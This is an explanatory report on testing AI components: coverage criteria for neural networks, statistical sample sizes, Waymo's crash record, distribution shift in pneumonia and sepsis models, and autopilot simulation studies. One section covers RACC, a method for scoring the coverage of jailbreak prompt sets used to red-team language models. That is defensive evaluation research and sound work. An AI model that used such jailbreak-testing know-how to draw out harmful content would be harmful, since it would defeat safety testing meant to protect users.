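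Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that this is not really a coverage criterion. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, and the tester then adds two more with outputs of +5 and −5. The average is zero both times, so the variances are

$$\frac{100+100}{2}=100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{100+100+25+25}{4}=62.5$$

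The larger suite scores lower even though it contains every test in the smaller one. This cannot happen with code coverage, because a line stays covered once any test in the suite has run it.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and chose to ignore any input that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tester starts with +10 and −10, the other two tests don't count and the score stays at 100. If the tester starts with +5 and −5, the score is first 25 and then 62.5.

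Kim and colleagues shuffled whole test sets 20 times to measure how much this matters in practice. For the VGG16 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest. On CIFAR-10, the largest gap for each network was between 0.84% and 4.22%. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score, although NLC is supposed to reflect every layer.

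A tester could reduce the shuffling problem by averaging NLC over several orders. The lack of a maximum is harder to work around, because without an equivalent of 100% a tester can't use NLC to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still help to generate tests or compare test suites. Simple neuron coverage has all the properties they ask for, since it never falls, doesn't depend on order and has a maximum. But it reached that maximum in the four-neuron example without revealing the missed pneumonia, so a criterion needs more than these properties to be informative.

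### Language models

Most of this research concerned image networks, but Ren and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They tested seven criteria on models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2, all much smaller and older than the leading models of 2026.

One experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. The researchers made a noisy version of each, with small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer unchanged, and an erroneous version, with similar changes that altered the answer. For example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" led a model to treat two different questions as equivalent.

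The noisy and erroneous texts raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models of Llama 2's type, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the noisy texts and by 22.1 with the erroneous ones. Overall, the erroneous texts added 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, or 0.28% according to another calculation in the same paper. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the coverage criteria did respond to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to tell from a rise in coverage whether the added tests had exposed errors or were merely new.

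### Coverage as a measure of variety

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that code coverage doesn't measure errors either. Testers use it to check that their tests are varied enough to reach different parts of a program, and neuron coverage might serve the same purpose.

Ren and colleagues found some support for this. They compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small selection of those texts many times. A good measure of variety should score the original set highest, followed by the larger altered set and then the smaller one. The criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. In a similar experiment, they gave a higher score to the set with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33 cases.

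The first experiment follows a design that Yuan and colleagues used for images, but Kim and colleagues question the expected order of scores. They found that altered copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the variety of the full CIFAR-10 test set, measured by how the network's neurons responded, so it is not obvious that a set of altered copies should always score lower. Still, a tester would want to know if 5,000 tests were near-copies of a few texts, and could get some indication of this from most of the criteria. But there are easier ways to find out. A tester who knows the categories can count them, and geometric diversity compares the inputs without running the model under test.

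Coverage may be more useful for generating tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 random alterations to texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, and 1,589 of them caused a wrong answer. They then kept alterations that raised coverage and altered those texts further. Guided by simple neuron coverage, this found 1,604 errors, hardly more than before. Guided by three criteria together, it found 2,045. The share of successful alterations thus rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, or by 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction puts the gain at 3.35%, but the results support 4.56.)

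Using coverage to guide the alterations found 29% more errors than the same number of random alterations. But measuring the three criteria took an extra 265 seconds, and more than two hours for translation and summarisation. Random alteration would need about 12,900 attempts to find 2,045 errors if its success rate stayed the same. Ren and colleagues don't report how long that would take, so it is unclear whether coverage finds more errors in the same amount of time.

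### Measuring only what matters for safety

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons in a language model have little to do with safety and only add noise to coverage. They propose criteria for judging sets of jailbreak prompts, which are requests meant to get a model to produce harmful content. The method works roughly like this:

1. The tester collects 100 harmful prompts from the categories of interest, known as the calibration set.
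2. The model processes them, and the tester records the outputs of its middle layers.
3. A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the 64 directions in which these outputs vary most.
4. The tester runs the prompts under assessment and measures how far each one goes in each direction.
5. Six criteria turn these measurements into coverage scores. The simplest is the share of directions in which at least one prompt passes a threshold.

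In the fourth step, the value for prompt $x$ in direction $j$ is

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\mathsf T}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's output, $\mu_0$ is the average output for the calibration set and $v_j$ is the direction.

Adding harmless prompts to a safety test should not raise its coverage score. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a test set, the average score on five neuron coverage criteria rose by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another, while RACC's average rose by only 0.76% and 2.68%. RACC's score also increased with the variety of harmful prompts. Among sets of 100 prompts, it was 52% higher for prompts from ten categories of harm than for prompts from two, while scores on the neuron criteria barely changed.

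They then used coverage to try to pick useful prompts from a pool in which half were harmless or merely reworded. After they had selected half the batches on the first benchmark, the ratio of useful prompts was 0.70 with RACC and 0.25 with the neuron criteria. Random selection would give about 0.5, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance. In another trial, they had picked about 110 successful attacks with RACC by the halfway point, compared with 89 with the neuron criteria.

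These results are good evidence that coverage can guide testing once someone has decided what it should count. However, the score then depends on the calibration set. When Wei and colleagues used prompts from categories outside this set, RACC's score was 25% lower than for prompts from categories inside it. They reasonably take this as a sign that RACC measures the intended concepts. But a tester who forgets a category of harm when choosing the 100 calibration prompts will get less credit for testing it later, and may reach a high score without testing it at all.

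The developer of the X-ray component could build a similar measure from 100 images of pneumonia. If none of them showed pneumonia behind the heart, the measure would probably give little weight to those cases, which are the ones the component misses.

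## How much a test sample can prove

Coverage criteria favour varied tests, but varied tests can still give a poor estimate of how often a system will fail in use. A more direct method is to test the system on cases picked at random from its intended use, count the errors and use the count to estimate how often it will fail on future cases. Nessler and colleagues want this to be the core of every conformity assessment. They compare it to randomised drug trials, and consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary.

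### Three elements of a valid test

Nobody can predict from the training process how a network with millions of parameters will behave, so an assessor has to measure it. According to Nessler and colleagues, a valid measurement needs:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough to draw random samples from
2. minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks
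3. a test on fresh cases, drawn independently and at random from that domain.

No formula gives the probability of every possible chest X-ray, so the definition of the domain has to describe a procedure for collecting one case at a time. For the X-ray system, the procedure might be to list all adults who come to the buyer's emergency department next year with a cough, fever or breathlessness and have an X-ray on one of its two machines, then have a computer pick patients from the list at random. Nessler and colleagues want such definitions to include details like the X-ray machine's specification, how staff position patients, and the patients' ethnicity. Outside engineers who know the field should all understand the definition the same way.

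The minimum performance a system must reach depends on how much harm its errors cause. Engineers ordinarily treat the likelihood of a failure as a given in risk management, but Nessler and colleagues make it a target for a learned component. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, its doctors estimate that the delay seriously harms 1 in 50 of those the system misses, and the hospital will accept two such cases a year. The system may miss at most 100 patients, or 10%. The AI Act leaves figures like this to the provider.

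If the sample includes 100 patients with pneumonia, the system passes with 4 misses or fewer. Ten misses would match the 10% limit exactly, but a system with a true miss rate above 10% could easily miss ten or fewer by chance. With a true miss rate of 10%, the chance of 4 misses or fewer is about 2%, while the chance of 5 or fewer is nearly 6%, which is above the 5% that statisticians usually accept.

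Nessler and colleagues go too far when they write that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in its domain definition and its statistical testing. Their test covers only the learned function. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest system, for instance, did well on its own but did not significantly help the dispatchers. But the developers learned this from a randomised trial, which is also a statistical test on fresh cases. An assessor can therefore apply the same three elements to the system and its users together, though this costs more.

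### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to certify every product with the same good set of X-rays, although doing so would be cheaper. Researchers can reasonably use a fixed test set to compare training methods, but a certificate concerns one particular model. Once a commercially important test set exists, information about it can reach the training process through similar images or through what the engineers remember, which makes the result invalid. Public benchmarks for language models have the same problem.

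This can happen without cheating. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the component, each of which really misses 10% of pneumonias, and tests them all on the same 100 pneumonia images. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will probably miss only about 5, and there is a 38% chance that at least one will pass by missing 4 or fewer. On a fresh sample of 100, that same version would miss about 10.

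Nessler and colleagues also reject rules that require training data to be representative. A developer who adds extra images of pneumonia behind the heart makes the training set less representative, but may well improve the component. They want developers to be free to do this, because only a test of the finished model can show whether it worked.

Every new version needs a new sample, and Nessler and colleagues accept that this will often take a lot of work. They allow testers to draw more cases from critical groups and adjust the calculation accordingly, or to use some synthetic cases, but only with a precise mathematical justification. They also limit their method mainly to "locked" systems, which don't change between assessments.

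They also point out that random sampling is limited because attackers don't pick inputs at random. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one typical question in a million, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a determined user may find it in an afternoon. Nessler and colleagues therefore think testers can measure a chatbot's answers to typical first questions, but not its resistance to people who search for a forbidden answer.

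### What a test without failures shows

The best possible result is a test with no failures at all. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is large, a long clean run is unlikely. By convention, testers rule out any value of $p$ that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

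$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3.00 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs 2,995 trials if none fail and about 4,740 if one does. A system that meets this requirement can still fail the test. For example, a system that fails once in 2,000 trials on average has half the allowed failure rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure.

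The formula shows that a sample proves least about small groups. Suppose the sample includes 30 patients with pneumonia behind the heart and the system flags all of them. This result excludes only miss rates above about 9.5%. It does rule out very high miss rates, since a component that missed half of such cases would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of flagging all 30. But if one patient in five has pneumonia and one pneumonia in 12 is behind the heart, the hospital needs about 1,800 random patients to find those 30. Showing a miss rate below 1% in this group would take about 18,000 patients. The hospital also has to establish which patients in the sample really have pneumonia, so most of the test's expense is radiologists' time.

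### Failures too rare to measure

Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around $10^{-8}$ failures per hour and holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. If the formula is applied to hours instead of trials, a system would have to run for about 300 million hours, or some 34,000 years, without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Testing 100 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

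This limit also applies to conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), reports how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait would be over a million years if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

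They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

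The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A plausible reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. An X-ray of pneumonia behind the heart is probably such an input, so three X-ray components from different companies might well miss the same patients.

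The one exception Butler and Finelli found is a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in tests. Testers can measure even extreme reliability in such a system. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only 16 days. The calculation assumes that testers can check each answer just as fast. They can't do this for X-rays, even though many learned components can process stored cases quickly.

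The same difficulty arises with conventional systems. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also warns that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What engineers can add to the test results

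Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the side of belief. An observer who knows nothing about a program and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should put the chance of a further $t$ hours without failure at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone who is confident in a million hours after this test must have been nearly as confident before it. It then matters whether that earlier confidence has a scientific basis.

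In conventional engineering, there is often good reason to expect a design to work in cases that were not tested. Engineers reuse proven designs, keep them simple and change only a small part at a time. They make structures stronger than necessary, since a bridge that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected one. They can sometimes prove that a design has a certain property.

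Littlewood and Strigini thought that conventional software benefits less from these methods than bridges do. Software has no clear equivalent of a load that engineers can double. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are, so it is hard to judge how much one program's success should count as evidence for the next. Even a perfect record with a development method supports only modest claims. After $n$ successes in $n$ projects, and with no other knowledge, the chance of success in the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance that the eleventh product will fall short is therefore one in 12. Littlewood and Strigini hoped that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems.

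It is even harder to show that a learned component is reliable. Retraining it can change any of its answers, so confidence in one version doesn't carry over to the next. Reviewers can't read its parameters as they would a short program. Nobody can prove that it recognises pneumonia, for example, without an exact definition of the disease.

The statistical limit is therefore the same for both kinds of software, but testers of a learned component have less evidence beyond the test results. This shortage matters little for the X-ray system's ordinary errors, which are frequent enough to count, but a great deal for a component that may fail only once in many million hours.

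### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are a good case for these calculations because there is now enough recorded driving to test them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. They started from the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

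| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, allowing for failures | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is 3 divided by the death rate. The second row is much higher because testers have to tell two similar rates apart, and Kalra and Paddock also wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The distance rises to 215 billion miles for a 5% reduction in the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles.

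Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This was clearly right for deaths but too pessimistic for ordinary crashes, because the distance needed falls quickly if the cars are much safer than human drivers rather than just 20% safer.

Google's project became the taxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes to those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

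| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Crash that set off an airbag | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be chance. Even for the three serious crashes, the usual 95% range for such a small count extends to about 9, which is about 85% below the human figure of 58. The comparison is more open to doubt, because police records omit many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its injury figure, using a national estimate that may not fit each city, but not in its figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Correcting those too would probably raise the human figures and make Waymo's record look even better. However, Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day.

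An independent study supports the general picture. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

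The mileage therefore supports a firm conclusion about frequent harms. Where Waymo operates, its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. This conclusion doesn't extend to other companies, which according to IIHS don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. It also doesn't extend to driving in snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities.

The evidence is thinner for particular kinds of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 for human drivers. But it had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 for human drivers, and that difference could easily be chance.

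For deaths, the mileage is still too small. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be slightly less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor standard for city streets, because it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

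Waymo can reasonably reply that serious injuries are a good guide to deaths, and that its cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence makes fewer deaths likely, but that conclusion depends on driverless cars causing deaths in roughly the same ways as people do. A rare software fault with no human equivalent would not appear in reconstructions of human crashes, and might not yet have appeared on the road.

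The total also combines many versions of the software, while Nessler and colleagues would want a new test for each. Suppose a new release drives 10 million miles. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and at Waymo's past rate the release would have about 7, so it would soon be clear if the release was no better than human drivers. But human drivers would have only about 2 serious-injury crashes, so a release as dangerous as the average driver would have a 12% chance of causing none.

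Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release, still holds. Most of the evidence on Waymo's cars comes from carrying passengers among other road users who had no say in it. Waymo uses the crash data as a check after release, and decides whether to release new software based on a safety case and other tests.

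## When tested situations differ from real ones

Waymo's crash record doesn't cover driving in snow, and every test on a random sample has a similar limit. If the buyer's hospital tests the X-ray system on this year's patients, the result holds for similar patients X-rayed on the same machines. It may not hold at another hospital, or at the same hospital after it replaces a machine. Doubling the sample only gives a more precise figure for the original population.

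### How data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it meets in use. Let $x$ be an X-ray image and let $y$ be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The probability of meeting a particular combination of the two is

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Different parts of this formula can change:

- **The inputs, $P(x)$.** The buyer's hospital X-rays many patients in bed with a portable machine, and the developer's three hospitals rarely did. The images look different, although a given image would still mean the same thing to a radiologist.
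- **The frequency of outcomes, $P(y)$.** Pneumonia becomes rarer in summer, but looks the same as in winter.
- **The relation between them, $P(y\mid x)$.** More patients arrive with lung injuries from vaping, which can cause similar cloudy patches without any infection. The same image now means pneumonia less often.

A change in frequency can matter even if the component works exactly as before. Suppose it flags 90% of pneumonias and 10% of other patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 180 of them and 80 others, so 69% of flags are correct. If only 50 have pneumonia, it flags 45 of them and 95 others, and 32% are correct. A physician who learned in winter to trust the flag would trust it too much in July. (The kinds of shift overlap, since a patient with a given image is also less likely to have pneumonia when the disease is rarer.)

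### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network much like the X-ray component performs at a new hospital. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test images.

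They scored the networks by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false ones. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
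| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The score was clearly lower elsewhere in three of the five comparisons. The other two, both in Indiana, are inconclusive because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The score of 0.931 misleadingly makes the network trained on both sources seem much better than the others. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well. In the combined test set, roughly 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH. The rule therefore ranks about 73% of pairs correctly, and another 25% or so are ties, which count half. That gives a score of about 0.86, in line with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues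 measured. When they tested the combined network on each source separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, hardly different from the networks trained on one source.

A network can easily identify where an image comes from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used features such as the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

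*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of it. To test whether this was happening, Zech and colleagues drew several groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were divided between the two sources. When both sources had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two sources but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are too uncertain to prove a fall there, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance. Making the shortcut more useful raised the test score without improving the network's performance at a new hospital.

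All the kinds of shift may have contributed to the main results. The sources used different equipment and had different rates of pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were looser, because they marked pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not separate these causes. Their networks are also old, and a developer with images from dozens of hospitals could make the hospital a much less useful clue for predicting pneumonia.

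Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency patients from inpatients without error. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Inpatients had pneumonia more often, so a network predicting pneumonia could also have used the type of machine as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

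Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many archived images of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that learned to find tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on their own patients. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged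 had the condition.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Distribution shift was probably only part of the reason. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions two others. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could respond to a suspicion doctors already had. Its developers had also compared it with labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis. A model can score well against such labels and do worse when researchers apply a clinical definition, even with the same patients.

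In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
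|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four. This time, its AUCs roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But those figures give a hospital little idea of how the model will perform on its own patients. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

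MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so even a low false alarm rate produced many false alarms for each real case. The two health systems with the lowest AUCs contributed data only from specialised referral centres, where patients are often sicker and sepsis tends to start later. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital.

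The table also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. No model could have given much warning of sepsis that developed so early, but a hospital that relies on the alerts needs to know about these patients.

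### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A shortcut raises the test score, so a suspicious tester might wonder why the score is so high. But a model can also depend on an irrelevant feature that doesn't affect its test score. Suppose the developer trains two versions of the X-ray component, and each gets about 900 of 1,000 test images right. The second version works well only on sharp images, which the machines at all three original hospitals produced. An older machine at the buyer's hospital produces slightly blurred images. The first version gets about 890 of 1,000 of these right, and the second gets about 700.

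The test gave the developer no reason to prefer the first version. More images from the same three hospitals wouldn't have helped, because they would have been sharp too.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting values. The models in a set did about equally well on an ordinary test, but their results varied much more on stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. For example, models that looked for eye disease in photographs differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* because the training data and the test score don't determine which function the developer gets.

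Even a good result at a second hospital therefore applies only to the version tested. Stress tests can reveal differences between versions, but only if the developer thinks of the right tests. A test with darkened images would not have exposed the version that fails on blurred images.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Engineers cannot test every condition, so they often test the worst one. If the worklist server can handle 500 images an hour, they don't need to check whether it can handle 50. Sifakis sums up this assumption as "if it can handle the worst, it can handle the best". When the assumption holds, engineers need far fewer tests.

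Sifakis argues that AI agents don't reliably meet this assumption, and cites a simulation study he co-wrote, which appeared in a journal in October 2026. The figures below come from its preprint, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024). The study examined four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones built into the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. The autopilots had to merge onto a main road, change lanes, cross a junction with a yield sign and cross one with traffic lights.

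Other studies sometimes count crashes that no driver could have avoided. Li and colleagues prevented this by calculating when a safe response exists. Suppose a car waits at a yield sign while another approaches at speed $v$ from a distance $d$. If the waiting car needs $t$ seconds to clear the junction, it can safely go first when

$$d \ge v\,t$$

Apollo needs about 5.4 seconds to clear the 24-metre junction from a standstill. In that time, the other car covers about 120 metres at the speed limit of 80 km/h. If it is nearer than that, Apollo can wait. The researchers then varied the distances, using smaller steps where the autopilot's behaviour changed. The results below are for a case with 80 metres of free road beyond the junction.

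| Distance of the other car | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 80 m | Waited safely |
| 120 to 200 m | Let the other car go first, but entered the junction while it was still there |
| 240 m | Did the same, and also stopped in the junction |
| 250 m or more | Crossed first, safely |

The situation becomes easier as the distance grows, but Apollo did well at 80 metres and badly at 200. A similar inconsistency led to a crash when Apollo merged from a standstill. With enough free road ahead, it waited when the other car was 85 metres away, drove into the other car's side when the distance was 90 metres, and merged safely at 95. A tester who tried only 85 and 95 metres would have missed the crash.

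Across 14,506 test cases, Li and colleagues counted 3,962 defects:

| Situation | Test cases | Cases with a defect | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 781 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 403 |
| Yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 221 |
| Traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 0 |

The other defects were breaches of traffic rules, software failures and cars stopping halfway and blocking the road. All four autopilots had defects, though not in every situation. Autoware had none in the lane-changing tests, but only because it stayed in its lane in all 381 cases.

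The 27% defect rate doesn't predict how often these autopilots would fail on a road, because the researchers deliberately focused on situations where failures were likely. They also acknowledge that companies may build commercial autopilots with more care, and Waymo's record suggests that at least one company does.

The study is also weaker evidence about AI than Sifakis implies. The simulator gave the autopilots the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so the study did not test whether a learned component could recognise a car. The faults were in the software that decides when to go, and Li and colleagues accept that some may result from "sloppy design". They conclude that developers should use traditional methods for these decisions and limit AI to perception.

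A follow-up study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to Sifakis's claim. It applied the same method to four autopilots that use neural networks for most of the steps from camera images to driving. All four had accidents, broke traffic rules, or left their route or the road in situations where a safe response was possible. Their top speeds were only 14 to 23 km/h, which may have hidden further faults. These failures show that the autopilots are unsafe, but finding out whether worst-case testing would mislead a tester requires comparing harder and easier cases.

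For the X-ray component, the worst case is unclear. A radiologist would probably choose a faint pneumonia partly hidden by the heart. But a network may be more likely to miss an obvious pneumonia in an image from an unfamiliar machine, a difference that a radiologist would barely notice. Worst-case testing remains reasonable where engineers can show that the cases they consider easier are also easier for the system, as with the worklist server. Otherwise they have to test those cases too, and worst-case testing saves little work.

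### Catalogues of scenarios

One response is to list the situations a system must handle and test them all. The Carla Leaderboard, a public test for autopilots, tests ten types of dangerous situation from an American government list of events that precede crashes. Every developer faces the same types, which makes results easier to compare, and the test is certain to include types that might almost never occur in random driving.

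But the 2025 autopilot study found that five of the ten types involve other road users who break the rules, or abnormal conditions such as damaged roads. In these, a safe response may not exist. The Leaderboard doesn't distinguish avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty for each incident:

$$\text{score}=R\times\prod_i p_i^{\,n_i}$$

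Here $n_i$ is the number of incidents of type $i$, and $p_i$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without an incident. A buyer would need separate results for each situation.

A catalogue also covers only the situations its writers thought of. A careful hospital might list portable machines, patients lying down and poor exposures, but it is much less likely to list an archive that stores one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers at Mount Sinai discovered this reversal only after their network had used it.

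### Detectors of shift

Software can also detect unfamiliar data. A simple shift detector records the brightness and contrast of the training images, compares each week's new images with them, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It needs no labels, so it can work long before anyone knows which patients had pneumonia. It would probably detect a new X-ray machine within days.

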